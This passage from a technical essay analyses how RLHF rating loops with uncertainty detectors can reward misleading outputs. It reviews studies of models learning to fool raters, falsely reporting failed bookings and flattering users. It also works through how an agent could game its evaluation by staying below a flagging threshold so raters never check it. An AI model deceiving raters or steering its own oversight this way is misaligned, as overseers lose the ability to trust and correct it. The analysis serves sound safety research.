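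The third reason is how the outputs are selected. Casper and colleagues describe language models that sound confident when they are wrong and get better ratings for it. If the human model has learned a similar bias from its raters, its high scores on unfamiliar outputs will partly reflect features that sway people.

A novel output isn't necessarily manipulative. The garbled summary and the results table are both novel, but the summary fools no rater and the table may be a real improvement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that fooling people is harder than fooling a model of human judgment. The policy trains on the model's scores and never sees the raters' own, so a trick that works on the model works on people only if it happens to carry over. This can happen without the policy intending to mislead anyone.

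### A worked example

Suppose raters approve or reject 1,000 ordinary outputs and 1,000 flagged ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary outputs | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 20 | 300 |
| Bad outputs that raters approve | 4 (20%) | 180 (60%) |
| Good outputs that raters approve | 882 (90%) | 630 (90%) |
| Approvals that are wrong | 4 of 886 (0.5%) | 180 of 810 (22%) |

Two things changed between the columns, and they matter to different degrees. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are bad, $f$ the share of bad outputs that raters approve, and $g$ the share of good outputs that they approve. Then

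$$\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{right approvals}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{f}{g}$$

This ratio is 63 times higher for the flagged outputs. A factor of 21 comes from the larger number of bad outputs, and a factor of 3 from how good those bad outputs look. If the flagged bad outputs had fooled raters no more often than ordinary ones do, 60 of 690 approvals, or 9%, would still be wrong. So approvals of flagged outputs can be much less reliable even if the outputs aren't especially misleading.

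The ratings are still worth having because raters catch 120 bad outputs that the policy might otherwise have learned to produce. But approval is only weak evidence that an output is good, because 30% of the flagged outputs were bad before rating and 22% of the approved ones are still bad. If raters approved bad outputs as often as good ones, approval would provide no information.

The mistakes are also easy to overlook. If a developer pools these 1,000 flagged outputs with 9,000 ordinary ones, 180 of the 216 wrong approvals come from the flagged outputs, which are a tenth of the data. Checking the raters' work on ordinary outputs would suggest that their approvals are almost always right.

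### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The oldest example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the results of Christiano and colleagues' project. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people compared video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

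Collecting ratings throughout training did not help, because the new answers contained the same mistake as the old ones. The human model predicted the verdicts correctly, so $m - v$ was small and nearly all the error was in $v - q$.

More ratings of the same clips could not have fixed this. Casper and colleagues explain that when raters see only part of the situation, what they see may not determine whether a behavior is good. A real grasp and a hand in front of the object can produce the same picture, and a model of human judgment has to give identical pictures the same score. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

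This shows that the failure can happen with real raters in a working loop. OpenAI does not report how often it happened. The cause was unusually simple, and the researchers could see and correct it.

### Raters judging a trained language model

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect in language models. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

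The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The raters were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

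For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two human models. They fitted one to people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same task, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two language models. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a human model, so they used a rule that imitated raters. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

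| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after training | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific human model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general human model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three setups, while correctness hardly improved. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

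Their comments suggest that before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while afterward they were consistent and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs also became harder to read. In one case, the original program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and raters found a missing condition just by reading it. The trained policy's program passed only 32.6%, but its logic was so tangled that raters resorted to writing three tests, all of which it passed.

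Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness instead of predicted approval. The share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less under this training, which suggests that the training signal caused the larger rise. The team tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at catching flaws that researchers had planted in a model, but this one did little better than guessing.

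Wen and colleagues trained for only one round, but their figures apply directly to the loop because the raters' verdicts on the trained policy's outputs are the ratings a developer would use for the next refit.

### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. On the question task, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and found that in 86% to 88% of cases they did not.

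The human models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. So the policy usually could not determine the right answer, and the human models could not reward it for being right, which left it to learn only how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

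They then repeated the training with the general human model but made three main changes. The policy and the human model both saw the full story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 because it can handle longer texts, and the policy reasoned in writing before it answered. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories explain most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. Either the newer language model or the written reasoning must have been enough to stop the decline, but they did not test the two separately.

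The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the human model lacked the story by design, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions the choice.

They acknowledge that their own check was limited, since they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. So they showed that a policy with enough information learns to be right more often, but not how often people would approve its remaining mistakes. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If fixing the setup raises the policy's accuracy from 50% to 72%, the share of approvals that go to wrong answers falls from 44% to 23%, even though raters still approve 70% of wrong answers.

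The programming result has fewer known problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense, unreadable programs. Still, most descriptions were complete, and the reward was a fair imitation of how the raters worked. Some of the effect would probably remain in a corrected run, but the measured size is not reliable.

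Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far standard training with paid raters leads models to do so. The faulty setup may be more relevant to flagged outputs than it first appears, because it shows what a policy learns when the training signal lacks the facts that decide whether an output is good. The robot hand had the same problem. A developer who sends raters novel outputs that they can't check may recreate those conditions without any bug in the code.

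### Feedback from users and feedback from paid annotators

Some developers also train on reactions from the people who use their products, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this using language models to play the users and supply the feedback. In each round, the policy talked to these simulated users, and the training program then used the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

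Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings. In one, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor feedback when the policy admitted it, so the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot therapist, and the policy learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

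In the therapy setting, the policy received a short description of each user. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, it learned to recognize them from the description and gave harmful replies to them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

This kind of targeting requires information about who is giving the feedback. Williams and colleagues explain that a policy normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They mention an exception for annotators who chat with the policy themselves, as the crowdworkers did in Anthropic's 2022 project, because those conversations can reveal what the annotator likes to hear.

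Users also have a personal interest in the answer. Someone who wants permission to quit their medication may reward a reply that a paid annotator would reject. So the therapy results probably don't carry over to flagged outputs that go to annotators. The booking results might, since an annotator who reads only the conversation also can't see that the booking failed.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of their users and wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. Their results show what a policy can learn if some people respond as the simulated users did, but not how many people do.

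A milder example comes from a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response and began withdrawing it three days later.

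*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test that randomly gave users different versions of a chat model. The developers had fitted a human model to predict when a user would react to a message with a heart. Giving its predictions a moderate weight in training raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The version trained with the heavy weight also began to end conversations for no reason. Perhaps people often leave a heart on a friendly goodbye, much as Meta's users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat.

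Controlled experiments have found similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, and trusted the model that wrote them more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with an AI set up to be objective than with the same AI given no special instructions (an average of 3.76 versus 4.41), and trusted it less (3.73 versus 4.26).

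*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people evaluate prepared replies about conflicts at work and in private life, ranging from critical to extremely flattering. People rated supportive replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once replies became openly sycophantic. Raters will therefore probably reject the most obvious flattery, but a policy trained on ratings like these would score best by giving the warmest reply that people don't recognize as flattery.

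### Testing selection and unfamiliarity separately

Selecting outputs with a model of human reactions can affect real people as well as the model's scores. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. The researchers fitted a reward model to 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. In one experiment, a program then sampled at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

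With open Llama models, this selection moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The falsehoods may be a by-product, since the selected replies contained more factual claims and telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. With models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points. Changing someone's mind also differs from getting a good rating from them. But choosing the best of 12 replies produced more convincing and less accurate replies, even though it is a weak form of selection compared with thousands of training steps.

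A small study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, shows the effect of unfamiliarity. High school graduates each judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek-R1 to hard science and math problems from an engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. In one condition, people saw only the answer, and in another they also saw an explanation supporting it.

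Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of approved answers that are wrong. The last row of the worked example shows the same quantity.

| Participant's familiarity with the problem | False trust, answer only | False trust, with an explanation in favor |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 51.0% | 37.3% |
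| "I cannot solve this" | 54.3% | 53.6% |

False trust was much higher on problems people could not solve than on those whose answers they knew, with or without an explanation. The groups were small, particularly the one that knew the answer, so the exact figures are uncertain. The problems were also unfamiliar to the participants, which is not quite the same as an output being unlike those people have rated before.

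Across all problems, the explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 60.4% to 74.0% for right answers and from 54.2% to 58.0% for wrong ones. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%.

These acceptance rates allow a rough check on the worked example, which assumed that raters approve 90% of good flagged outputs and 60% of bad ones. If 30% of flagged outputs were bad and raters approved them at the same rates as the people who saw an explanation in favor, 25% of approvals would be wrong, close to the example's 22%. The 30% is still a guess, because none of these experiments used a detector to choose what people saw, so none measured how many flagged outputs are bad.

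## What retraining does with mistaken ratings

Once raters approve a bad output, the retrained human model confidently predicts approval of similar outputs, and the detector stops flagging them. Developers then lose the reason they had to distrust the output before the query, although it is still just as bad.

### One misleading output, followed through a round

Suppose a policy starts reporting drug trials in a table that counts only the patients who finished. The table looks exact, but it makes a drug look better than it is if many patients stopped taking it. The human model predicts a score of 2.4 with an uncertainty of 1.0, as it did for the earlier results table. Under pessimistic scoring, this table also gets 1.4, below the 1.6 for an ordinary summary, so the policy has little incentive to use it.

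The uncertainty exceeds the detector's threshold, so developers ask 24 raters to score the table. None of the raters has read the trial report, and their scores average 2.4.

The textbook chapter *Regression* gives exact formulas for the refit in simple models that predict a normal distribution for each score. For a single kind of output, with a starting prediction $m$ and uncertainty $s$, they reduce to

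$$s_{\text{new}}^2=\left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad m_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{new}}^2\left(\frac{m}{s^2}+\frac{n\,\bar v}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of new ratings, $\bar v$ is their average and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error in each. With $\sigma^2$ at 1, the 24 ratings lower the uncertainty from 1.0 to 0.2 and leave the prediction at 2.4. The table's pessimistic score rises to 2.2, well above the ordinary summary's 1.6.

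The average rating $\bar v$ appears in the formula for the prediction but not in the one for the uncertainty, so a wrong rating lowers the uncertainty as much as a right one. If the raters had noticed the missing patients and given an average of −1.0, the prediction would have dropped to −0.86, but the uncertainty would still have fallen to 0.2.

The other detectors behave similarly. Cosine distance does not depend on the ratings. Xu and colleagues' measure depends on the predicted probability $p$ only through $p(1-p)$, which is the same whether raters favor the table nine to one or reject it nine to one. If the raters agree on a wrong score, every member of an ensemble learns it, and a prediction interval narrows around it.

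The effect on the policy can be large. With a KL penalty of 0.1, a rise of 0.8 points makes the table about 3,000 times as common relative to ordinary summaries. If the original policy used the table in one summary in 1,000, the best policy would use it in one in 7,400 before the refit and in 29% after it. The KL penalty still limits use of the table somewhat, unless developers reset the reference policy to one that has already adopted it.

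Developers are also unlikely to ask raters about the table again. Its estimated lead over an ordinary summary is still 0.6, but the uncertainty of that lead falls from 1.0 to 0.2, which reduces the value of learning the true lead from 0.169 to less than 0.0001. Retraining also lowers the uncertainty of similar outputs. Another table that leaves out side effects may have nearly the same features, so its uncertainty drops before anyone has rated it.

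In this example a wrong rating is worse than no rating, because without a rating, pessimistic scoring would have kept the table rare. It would also have kept an honest table rare, which is why developers asked for ratings.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

More ratings help when raters make mistakes by chance. If each rater independently picks the worse of two summaries 40% of the time, a majority of 9 raters is wrong 27% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which assumes that voters are independent and that each is right more often than not. The raters don't have to be equally good. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), a majority can reach any accuracy if there are enough raters who do better than guessing.

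When an output fools most people, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater independently errs with probability 0.6, a majority of 9 is wrong about 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right shrinks toward zero as voters are added.

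Raters can make the same mistake without influencing each other. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider jurors who independently interpret the same evidence, which may be misleading. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. When raters judge a flagged output, the evidence is whatever appears on their screens.

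Suppose 30% of flagged outputs are bad, and 30% of those look good even to an ideal judge who sees only the screen. All the good outputs look good to this judge, and each rater agrees with the judge 80% of the time. If one rater decides on each output, 17% of approvals are wrong. With a majority vote of nine raters, 12% are wrong, and with an unlimited number, 11% are. The first few extra raters remove most of the careless mistakes, and paying for more barely reduces the share of wrong approvals.

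A developer may be able to recognize shared error by checking whether some raters' mistakes predict others'. If ten raters have approved a summary that the developer knows is bad, an eleventh probably will too. If the mistakes were purely random, the first ten answers would not help predict the eleventh. *Jury theorems* concludes that very large groups, though supposedly infallible, are not so in almost all real applications.

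A human model fits the proportion of raters who choose each output instead of taking a majority vote, but shared errors affect it in the same way. If 60% of raters choose a misleading summary over an honest one, the best fit gives the misleading summary a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. After ten ratings, the standard error is about 0.65, so the sign of the lead is still in doubt. After a thousand, it is about 0.065, and the human model wrongly favors the misleading summary with little statistical uncertainty.

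Raters' circumstances may also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. It proposes ways to test this but does not measure it. It also points out that correlated errors reduce the effective number of ratings. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ ratings are equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a thousand ratings are equivalent to about ten.

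Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, work out how much mistaken comparisons can cost. In their model, an adversary sees each pair and the true preference, and may reverse up to $C$ of the $T$ answers. With $d$ features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their method loses at most about

$$d\sqrt{T}+dC$$

in total compared with always choosing the best output. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

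The first term comes from ordinary randomness. With 10 features and a million comparisons, it is 10,000, or 0.01 per comparison, and this loss per comparison shrinks as $T$ grows. If the adversary reverses 1% of the answers, the second term is 100,000, or 0.1 per comparison, and stays at that level however many comparisons follow. A misleading output can reverse people's answers without an adversary, though these reversals may do less harm than the ones an adversary would choose.

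Di and colleagues' method gives less weight to comparisons the model is uncertain about. In the loop, these include most ratings of flagged outputs, so the same protection would slow learning from the ratings that developers made a special effort to collect. The analysis also focuses on cases where only a minority of the feedback is adversarial. Even if that is true of the whole dataset, most ratings of one new kind of output may be wrong.

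### How a slight bias becomes a common behavior

A policy can adopt a behavior much more strongly than raters favor it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes answers that either agree with a false belief the user has stated or correct it. The researchers assume unlimited comparisons and a human model flexible enough to fit them exactly, so neither too little data nor a poor fit can explain the amplification.

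A mixed pair contains one answer that agrees with a false belief and one that doesn't. The human model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs, are above zero. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every mixed pair, agreeing answers lead by only 0.2 points. But with a KL penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that agreed with 10% of false beliefs before training would then agree with 45%.

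Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without causing this, because a few firm rejections can outweigh many slight preferences. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs but only 5% of the time in the rest. The average log-odds of picking the agreeing answer are then −0.11, so the human model scores corrections higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment measured the finished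 reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from human raters.

### Good answers that carry an unwanted trait

Raters can also pass on a flaw without misjudging anything. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee used a language model whose better answers tended to have an unwanted trait that the worse ones tended to lack. In the main experiment, the trait was needless use of the word "AI". Raters who pick the better answer also pick the trait, and the label records only which answer they chose. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also notes that such labels omit the reason for a preference.

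GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer (chosen) with the worst (rejected). The trait appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without the word 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content.

People made similar choices. Twenty participants each picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. The researchers dropped seven prompts on which someone had picked the same answer as both best and worst. The trait appeared only in the best answer on 36.05% of the remaining 993 prompts and only in the worst on 1.31%.

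A human model fitted to GPT-4.1's picks learned to score answers with the word higher, and it did so in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training the policy against this model raised the share of answers with the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

The ratings caused only part of this. Hahm and colleagues also used reward models that preferred answers without the word, but selecting the highest-scoring answers still made the word more common because this policy's better answers contained it. To isolate the effect of the ratings, they trained two policies that had no link between the trait and quality. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the trait had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Biased data can therefore spread a trait to a policy without this link, but the increase was much smaller.

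The researchers mixed such pairs into an ordinary dataset at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. The trait's spread emerged at 5%, where the effect was comparable to that of the original data. If a tenth of a developer's comparisons came from flagged outputs, the data would reach 5% once half of those flagged pairs had the same trait only in the chosen answer.

Even when the trait was only weakly linked to quality, picking the best of 16 answers raised the trait's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the link was negligible.

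Hahm and colleagues then tested whether retraining would fix the problem. In each new round, they took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They fitted a new human model to all the pairs and trained the original policy against it. The trait spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four, and round five largely suppressed it.

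| Round | Trait only in chosen answer | Trait in both | Trait in neither | Trait only in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

The percentages fell because the pool tripled over the same period, from 5,120 pairs to 15,360, not because the evidence for the trait was disappearing. The number of pairs with the trait only in the chosen answer rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590, while the number with it only in the rejected answer stayed at about six.

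So the later rounds collected almost no evidence against the trait. By the end of each round, nearly all of the best policy's answers had it, so both answers in most new pairs had it. The human model can learn from these pairs what else makes an answer good, but not whether the trait helps or hurts. Shapira and colleagues explain that only pairs in which one answer has a trait and the other lacks it can create a gap in average score between the two kinds of answer.

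In the idealized setting, dilution would not help, because the remaining mixed pairs favor the trait as heavily as before. The easing in round five therefore probably depended on how a real human model fits limited data, and developers can't count on it. It also came with slower improvement in answer quality, which GPT-4.1 judged by comparing each policy's answers with the original policy's.

The researchers built their model to show this pattern and leave open whether ordinary training produces it. GPT-4.1 supplied all the labels outside the survey, including those for the five rounds, so the experiment does not show how human raters would respond to the later policies.

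### When another round corrects the error

Repeated rounds of retraining helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the simulated rater was right by definition. When raters are misled, each round moves the learned model of human judgment closer to a wrong verdict.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a policy supplies its own rewards. One method rewards whichever answer the policy gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the method mistakenly rewards every copy of it and fails to reward any right answers. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem 16 times, giving the same wrong total 8 times and the right total 4 times. Then 12 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If training makes the wrong total appear 12 times and the right one twice, 14 rewards are wrong.

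In arithmetic experiments, policies that rewarded their own answers accumulated errors of this kind and came to reward too many wrong answers. Human raters depend less on the policy, since they can reject an answer even when the policy gives it every time. Their ratings reinforce the policy's mistakes only when its outputs mislead them.

Let $f$ be the share of raters who would choose a particular output over an honest alternative. Each refit moves the output's predicted lead toward $\ln\big(f/(1-f)\big)$, so more ratings correct the human model if $f$ is below one half, as it is for a garbled summary, and reinforce the error if $f$ is above one half.

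A developer could fix the unwanted word "AI" by collecting ratings on pairs of equally good answers, at least with GPT-4.1 as the rater, because GPT-4.1 usually rejected the answer with the word in such pairs. The table that leaves out patients is harder to fix, because raters who see only the summary have no reason to object to it.

New information can change $f$. Raters might read the trial report or see the table next to an otherwise identical one with a row for the patients who dropped out, which makes the omission obvious. Suppose 100 old comparisons favor the misleading table 60 to 40, but only 20% of raters would choose it over the table with the extra row. If the human model treats both sets alike, 34 new comparisons are enough to bring the misleading table's share of all picks below half.

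The loop may never collect those 34 comparisons, because the detector has stopped flagging the table and a policy that writes every trial summary this way no longer produces an honest table to compare it with. Raters would see the misleading table again if they rated a random sample of outputs, since it is now common. But if they see the same screen as before, they will pick the misleading table in about 20 of 34 more comparisons.

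## Whether the agent gains by steering the questions put to people

The misleading outputs described so far could arise from selection alone, without an agent trying to mislead anyone. The effect in *Alignment Tampering* does not require the model to be aware of its training, yet it also spread traits that look purposeful. The researchers tested nine traits besides the word "AI", including promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made all nine more common.

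Each rater's answer changes the next human model, which will score the agent's later outputs. If those later scores matter to the agent, it may gain by influencing which questions people answer.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to any complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives the probability $P(R\mid h)$ that each reward function is the right one after history $h$. The agent maximizes its expected reward under whichever function it ends up with, so it can get a high reward either by performing well or by ending up with an easier goal.

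Armstrong and colleagues define three kinds of learning process:

- **Uninfluenceable:** the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, $\mu$, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Formally, $P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$.
- **Unriggable:** the agent's policy $\pi$ can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. From any point in the history, the average $\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$ is the same for every policy.
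- **Riggable:** some policies do change that average.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to influence.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The kind of learning process depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

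| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" independently, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an already settled fact. If they answer independently, the child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, so the process is unriggable. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides which career is right, because no fact about the world does.

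An agent can still gain by manipulating its reward when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. White and black are each still 50% likely to be the side that has to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

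A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point whatever the career, the child in the last row still asks her, because doing so yields a reward of 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses such an action. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions leads the agent to choose one.

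The agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues put money one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, however, its reward was an even mix of the two goals, so going straight for the money earned $0.5\times10-0.1=4.9$. Asking would have left it with less than 1. The agent learned not to ask, even though it could predict the answer. Under the doctor goal, its behavior was worth −0.1, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the stethoscope.

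### Removing the influence, and what it costs

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone will write on a note in an hour could write the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward function someone would have written had it never been turned on, it gains nothing by writing the note.

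In general, developers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward function as the one the process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. When the agent knew she would say "banker", it went straight to the money and earned 9.9. An agent with the original learning process went to ask her first and earned 9.5.

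This protection depends on choosing a good default. If the default is the mother's advice, the agent will follow it even when the father's is better. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance.

Fixing the goal early can also preserve bad judgments. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward model from a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would have come to question them, which they call "reward lock-in".

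The natural default for the rating loop is the policy from before training. But if raters saw only that policy's outputs, they would never have judged a summary with a results table. The agent would then have to predict their opinion of something unlike anything they had rated, which is the problem the loop was built to solve.

### When the agent's output decides whether people are asked

When a detector's score determines which outputs go to human raters, the agent can influence its own evaluation by choosing outputs that raise or lower that score. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies a similar problem, in which an agent's actions can determine whether it observes its rewards. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it receives a penalty while monitoring is on. The best policy is to reach the goal with monitoring off, because the reward counts whether or not the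 agent observes it.

An agent could gain by keeping its outputs just below the uncertainty threshold that sends them to raters. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the human model overrates summaries packed with statistics, which raters would reject. A summary with ten statistics scores 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.6, and one with eight scores 2.3 with an uncertainty of 0.45. If the agent uses ten, the detector flags the summary, raters reject it, and retraining lowers the scores of both styles. The agent's best option in the second round is then an ordinary summary at 1.8, for a total of 4.2 over two rounds. If the agent uses eight both times, raters see neither summary and it earns 4.6.

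The agent could also gain by prompting a question whose answer will help it. Under pessimistic scoring, an ordinary summary scored 1.6, and the table that left out trial dropouts scored 1.4 before raters approved it and 2.2 afterward. An agent that produced the table twice would lose 0.2 points in the first round and gain 0.6 in the second, scoring 3.6 in total instead of the 3.2 from two ordinary summaries.

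An honest table with the same scores and ratings would benefit the agent just as much, so this incentive can also lead to useful exploration. The incentive depends on the answer the agent expects from raters, whether or not that answer is correct. The agent gains by avoiding a question if it can tell that the human model has overrated its output. If the human model's predictions were right on average given everything the agent knew, the agent could not expect a question to lower its score.

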